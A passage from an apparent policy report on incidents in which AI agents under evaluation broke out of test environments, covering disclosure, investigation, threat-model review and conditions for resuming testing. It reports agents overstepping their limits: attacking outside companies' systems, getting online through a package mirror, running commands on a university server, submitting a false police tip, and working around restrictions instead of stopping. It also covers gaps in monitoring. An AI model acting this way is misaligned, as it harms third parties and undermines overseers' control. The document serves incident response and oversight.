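Evaluators should record separate dates for the first action, the discovery, the first notice and publication, so that readers can see which stage was slow. In August, the office of US Representative Casar had to ask Anthropic by letter when each test began, when the model gained access to other companies' systems and when Anthropic learned of it (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

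### Reporting and early disclosure

NIST's workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a government body, from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. The US guide covers both. Operators should first meet any legal duty to report to CISA or law enforcement. They can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which system it compromised.

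A common format would make the reports comparable. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes covering the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. For AISI, the report might say that the assignment was to solve a cyber range, the boundary crossed was an attack on outside systems, the evidence was a network alert and transcripts, all runs were ended within an hour, and there was no evidence of harm. Even these few details would let another evaluator check whether its own tests have the same weakness.

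The best argument for telling the public early is that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, as PBS and Android Authority report. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents nine days later. Without OpenAI's statement, the victims might have waited much longer to hear about them.

Early disclosure also carries risks. A detailed account may help attackers if the weakness has not been fixed, and victims may not want publicity. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the outside organisations at the request of some of them. The first explanation may also be wrong. Anthropic had to revise its account of what its models had believed.

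The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve legal privilege, which can keep certain communications out of court. This could conflict with the agencies' advice to share timelines and transcripts. But privilege generally protects legal advice, not the underlying facts, so an evaluator can keep a factual timeline separate from its lawyers' analysis and share the timeline with victims.

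A developer can disclose information about an incident without publishing everything. Rep. Casar asked Anthropic to release its logs publicly, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not done so and had not fully answered most of his questions. Anthropic had reason to withhold raw logs, which may contain attack methods and victims' data. But the letter says Anthropic also didn't answer how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and the company could give that number without revealing attack methods or victims' data.

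A sensible sequence is to warn victims privately as soon as possible, publish a short statement once the immediate danger is over, and then publish a technical report. AISI published its main account and technical report together, a week after the alert. It said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. An evaluator that admits such gaps can publish early without having to defend a mistaken theory later.

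### Who should investigate the cause?

The US agencies tell operators to find the root cause, not just fix the weakness the agent used, according to the Russian-language article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). OpenAI's experience shows why, because agents found another route to the internet on 8 July, one day after it resumed testing with a repaired package repository.

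METR argues that independent researchers should lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. A developer has an incentive to blame a faulty setting, which it can fix quickly, rather than training that may have affected every model it sells. METR also has an interest, since it does this kind of work and would be an obvious candidate. Its conflict of interest is a reason to have several qualified investigators, but it doesn't weaken the case for using outsiders.

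As The Decoder summarises METR's proposal, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred during training.

Access to the models is most useful for learning whether the behaviour was a fluke, because a transcript shows only what an agent did once. Anthropic replayed its runs and found that a model that had stopped its own attack usually continued it in the replays. METR and Redwood could not do the same for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not let them run it.

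For deeper investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. If a model trained without certain tasks no longer probes its surroundings, those tasks probably contributed to the probing. This result is much stronger evidence than the agent's written reasoning, but the test requires more training, which could be expensive for a large model.

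Developers have legitimate security concerns about letting outsiders run a model that has just broken into another company. Investigators could work on the developer's premises and in a closed environment, as long as they choose the experiments themselves. METR also suggests narrower initial investigations to establish basic facts sooner. AISI plans an independent review with METR of AISI's own incident, and was still agreeing the review's scope when it published its report.

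## When is a threat model out of date, and who decides that testing may resume?

AISI accepted the risk of open internet access when testing earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. All its evaluations except the cyber ranges already had fine-grained network controls, even though an agent on a cyber range has the instructions and tools to attack something.

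Accepting a risk means guessing what a particular agent will try and what it can do, and both change with the model. In AISI's later simulations, GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, but GPT-6 Astra did so in more than a quarter of its runs. An evaluator who had accepted that risk based on GPT-5.5's results would soon have been badly wrong. A new model can also be safer than the last, as Anthropic's replacements for Mythos 5 seemed to be, but the evaluator often learns this only by running the test that still needs approval.

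Small models need a review too. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

### What a clean record is worth

By the 3/n rule, 122 independent runs without an incident are still compatible with an incident rate of about 2.5% per run. People often cite this kind of record to defend an old setting. The table shows what that upper bound implies for the next batch of 200 runs.

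| Clean runs so far | Highest rate still compatible | Chance of at least one incident in the next 200 runs, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 2.5% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

These figures assume that the model and the set-up stay the same. A clean record supports much less about a different model. Suppose AISI had tested its five other models before Mythos 5. Those five took no out-of-scope actions in 44 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on their rate. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its runs, or about 9% if we discount the runs that may have followed another agent's trail, as in the earlier illustration. Both rates are above 7%, so the bound, though fair for the five models, would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5.

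An evaluator who thinks the old runs are still somewhat informative could count each as a fraction of a run. If each counts as a tenth, the 122 runs count as about 12, and the bound rises to about 25% by the 3/n rule, or 22% by the exact formula. The tenth is a guess, and nobody has measured the right discount. An evaluator could also reasonably ignore the old runs, given how differently the models behaved in AISI's test.

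The monitoring also has to be good enough that a clean record means no incidents happened. If it catches only half of all incidents, the 2.5% becomes 5%. Anthropic's tests with Irregular had an apparently clean record from January until July.

### Seven reasons to look again

Any of these events should trigger a review:

- A new model or checkpoint arrives. Mythos 5 inherited the internet access that AISI had accepted for older models.
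- Someone removes a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one setting disabled the filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for almost a year. It also disabled the logging of flagged traffic, so staff lost the evidence that might have alerted them.
- Someone adds a tool or a network route. The package mirror gave the cyber range a possible way out and a place where agents could leave messages.
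- Runs become longer or more numerous. If one run in 10,000 causes an incident, going from 200 runs to 2,000 raises the chance of at least one from 2% to 18%.
- A near miss occurs. One of OpenAI's agents tried and failed to misuse the package repository less than three weeks before others got online through it.
- Another organisation has an incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to do the same.
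- A monitor fails a test. When METR found whole categories of activity that never reached Anthropic's monitors, any threat rating that relied on those monitors needed a new score.

The harness can detect several of these changes automatically. Before each batch, it can compare the checkpoint, safeguards, tools, network settings and number of runs with the approved set-up record, and block the batch if anything differs. A named person needs to read reports of incidents elsewhere and consider whether the same thing could happen here.

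If the developer supplies a new checkpoint each week, a full review of each one would be impractical. The team can instead rescore only the rows of the threat table that a change affects, and save the full review for changes that affect a row with a severity of 5.

Some changes happen without any event that would trigger a review. A website on the allowlist adds a messaging feature, or the one person who understood the gateway leaves. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the allied guidance of May 2026 tells organisations to assess agents continuously against evolving threat models. Few teams will manage to do this continuously, but they can give every approval an expiry date. After 90 days, say, the harness blocks new batches until someone renews the approval. Ninety days is a judgement, and a team that tests new models every month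 should choose a shorter period. The main benefit is that testing stops if everybody is too busy to think about the threat model, instead of continuing under the old decision.

### Changing one row after a near miss

Suppose that in run 61 on the range with the package mirror, an agent saves a small file to its mirror, which is supposed to be read-only. The alarm goes off and the harness pauses the batch. Staff then find that all ten mirrors in use keep their files on one shared disk, so an agent in another run could easily have opened the file. This is a near miss, because no agent did and no information passed between runs. The row for contact between runs changes as follows.

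| | Before | Until the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A separate, read-only mirror for each run | The same, but staff know it has failed | A separate mirror and a separate disk for each run |
| Evidence | Staff read the settings | The file from run 61 | Before each batch, a script tries to save a file in one run, and scripts in the others look for it |
| Warning signal | Any attempt to write to a mirror | No runs, so none needed | Any attempt to write, or any file outside the approved set |
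| Stopping rule | Pause every run in the batch | Start no runs | Stop every run in the batch |
| Risk left: L × S | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The likelihood falls only to 2 after the fix, because the team's earlier score of 1 was based on a setting that nobody had tested. The row now ties with the misled monitor for the highest remaining risk.

The near miss also raises doubts about other rows. The set-up record lists the scorer as being on a separate machine, but the mirrors were supposed to be separate too. Before restarting, staff should find out whether the scorer's machine uses the same disk.

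### Searching old runs for unfamiliar behaviour

The agent in run 61 may not have been the first to save a file, so a review should include a search of stored runs. Searching for a known behaviour is fairly easy. To find behaviour that nobody has described yet, the evaluator can search for anything the set-up record did not permit, including unlisted destinations, credentials that nobody issued, and passes without the required steps. This does not require a theory of what the agent was trying to do.

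Reading a random sample of transcripts in full can also reveal unexpected problems, but it will probably miss rare ones. If reviewers read 300 transcripts and find no problems, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of problems they would have recognised. But six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved break-ins, and a random sample of 300 would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of them.

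What a search finds depends heavily on its definition of a problem. Anthropic has described several searches, each with a different target:

- In July it looked for unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. It found three incidents and missed a fourth.
- In August it reported running automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models, looking for sandbox escapes and misconfigurations. Anthropic found no escapes from its own sandbox tooling. It did find various misconfigurations that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox.
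- In September it reported its wider search for signs of internet access, in which Anthropic found no further cases as severe as the first four.

Anthropic discovered the police tip nineteen days after publishing the September results. An agent that fills in a public form hasn't broken into anything, so a search for serious intrusions could easily miss it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups cases of this milder kind of behaviour into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and bypassing limits on a web-fetching tool. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after the university's public analysis tool returned an error. Search Engine Journal reports that in another case, an unreleased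 model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact.

In most of them, an agent worked around a restriction when it could have stopped, which is close to what Lu predicted of agents that keep trying. The October report doesn't show that this behaviour was becoming more common, because Anthropic had widened what it counted.

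In August, AISI announced an audit of its past evaluations, but it does not appear to have published the results. Companies have disclosed about 30 cases, while the security executive writing in TechRadar puts the likely number at over 80 by his own count. Neither number is a rate, but together they suggest that many organisations with old transcripts still have cases to find.

### What changed before testing resumed

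Anthropic has given the most detailed account of a restart. After learning of the incidents, it paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. The external evaluations had resumed by 31 August, less than six weeks after the OpenAI disclosure that prompted Anthropic's search.

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. Outside testers had to accept the rules on scope, isolation and monitoring described earlier. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This is a good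 condition, as long as someone uses planted events to test whether such runs are detected and stopped.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* includes the transfer of 150 product engineers to security as part of the response. According to Anthropic's own post, the transfer was part of a security drive that began in April, before the incidents came to light. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members returned to their old work. Such criteria are useful for any pause because they set the conditions for restarting before people become impatient. But Anthropic concedes that the drive missed evaluations, especially third-party ones, which shows that a company can spend months improving its defences and still leave a whole activity out of its threat model.

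For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Most of it has resumed, with a version of the classifier modified so that training would not teach the model to evade it. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until a person could review them or an updated classifier was ready. Restarting in stages limits the damage if the new controls are weak.

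In October, Anthropic extended its cut-off of live internet access to all internal evaluations, Search Engine Journal reports. It had also ended the automated test that produced the police tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times.

OpenAI's restart in July went much worse, because its agents were back online by the next day. The company announced further pauses in August and September. The September pause covered evaluations of its most capable models as well as training.

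The US agencies' guide was published after all of these restarts. According to National Law Review's summary, operators should rebuild from verified copies of the weights, harness, container images and tool settings, and patch or report any vulnerability the agent used. They should then confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work. They should also record the decision to restart and the risk they are accepting. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem with its modified classifier.

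Replaying the incident, as the guide suggests, is worthwhile, but OpenAI would probably have passed such a test. Its agents used a different route in July, so replaying June's activity against the repaired repository might have shown only that the old route was closed. Rerunning the model once is not much better because its outputs can vary, a problem ExecutiveGov reported from the NIST workshop. Before testing resumes, the evaluator should also have people and agents in a closed environment make many fresh attempts to get out.

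### Writing down the case for a restart

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and the debate about applying them to advanced AI is still new.

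Restarting a test needs a narrower argument, because it covers only one environment and one batch of runs. For the range with the package mirror, the top claim might be that no run in the next batch can harm anyone outside the range. Each supporting claim needs evidence and a description of the event that would require withdrawing it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Withdrawn if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the internet | All 40 test connections failed this morning | Anyone adds a tool, service or route |
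| Runs cannot exchange information | A file saved in one run was invisible in the other nine | Any two runs share a disk or service |
| The agent cannot get from its virtual machine to the host | Two weeks of escape attempts, none successful | A more capable model arrives, or someone finds a new flaw |
| Staff would notice an attempt | The monitors caught all 30 planted events | A monitor changes or misses an event |
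| Staff could stop the runs in time | A shutdown drill took four minutes | The number of machines grows |

This format suits a threat model that has to change because the third column makes most of the review triggers part of the approval. If someone installs a new tool, for example, the old approval clearly no longer applies.

A safety case can still be convincing but wrong. Its writers usually want the test to go ahead, and they can support only the claims they thought to include. A case written for the range before run 61 might well have cited the mirrors' settings as evidence that the runs were separate. The approver should ask someone outside the team to spend a day trying to refute the argument, and record the attempt whether or not it succeeds.

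### Who should approve

The US agencies leave the final decision with senior leadership, and there are good reasons to do so: leaders can delay a product, pay for repairs and answer for the result, and they can usually decide within a day. But they also have deadlines, and a paused test may be holding up a release worth a lot of money.

Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators working inside the developer to carry out targeted investigations after serious incidents and material changes. These investigations can begin sooner if the parties agree on access beforehand. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Under the proposal, the evaluators publish findings and recommendations, and a senior employee is formally accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer publishes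 which recommendations it will adopt. The evaluators cannot veto a restart, but leaders would find it harder to restart quietly against their advice.

According to the same paper, Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its AI safety statute. A yearly audit can't serve as approval to resume testing, because a developer may test several new models between audits. The federal guide is voluntary, although National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and a standing community to share lessons, but it has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

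Requiring outside review for every restart would overwhelm the few organisations able to do it. Internal approval seems enough when a fault stayed inside the environment and staff have tested the repair. Developers should get an outside review before restarting when an agent has reached someone else's system, when the same control has failed twice, or when they can't explain what happened. OpenAI met the second condition on 7 July, because agents had got online through the repository in May and taken it over in June.

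Delaying tests also creates risk. Developers use cyber evaluations to learn what a model can do before the public or their own staff use it. If testing stops for six weeks and the release date stays the same, outsiders avoid the risks of the tests but may face a model that nobody has properly examined. A pause in testing should therefore also delay any release that depends on the results. The pause can be partial, with tests on a verified closed range continuing while staff repair the ones that need a connection.

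A week-long review won't fit into the two or three days Irregular usually has for its tests. A developer that wants outside testers to stop when something looks wrong has to give them enough time to stop, fix the problem and still finish.
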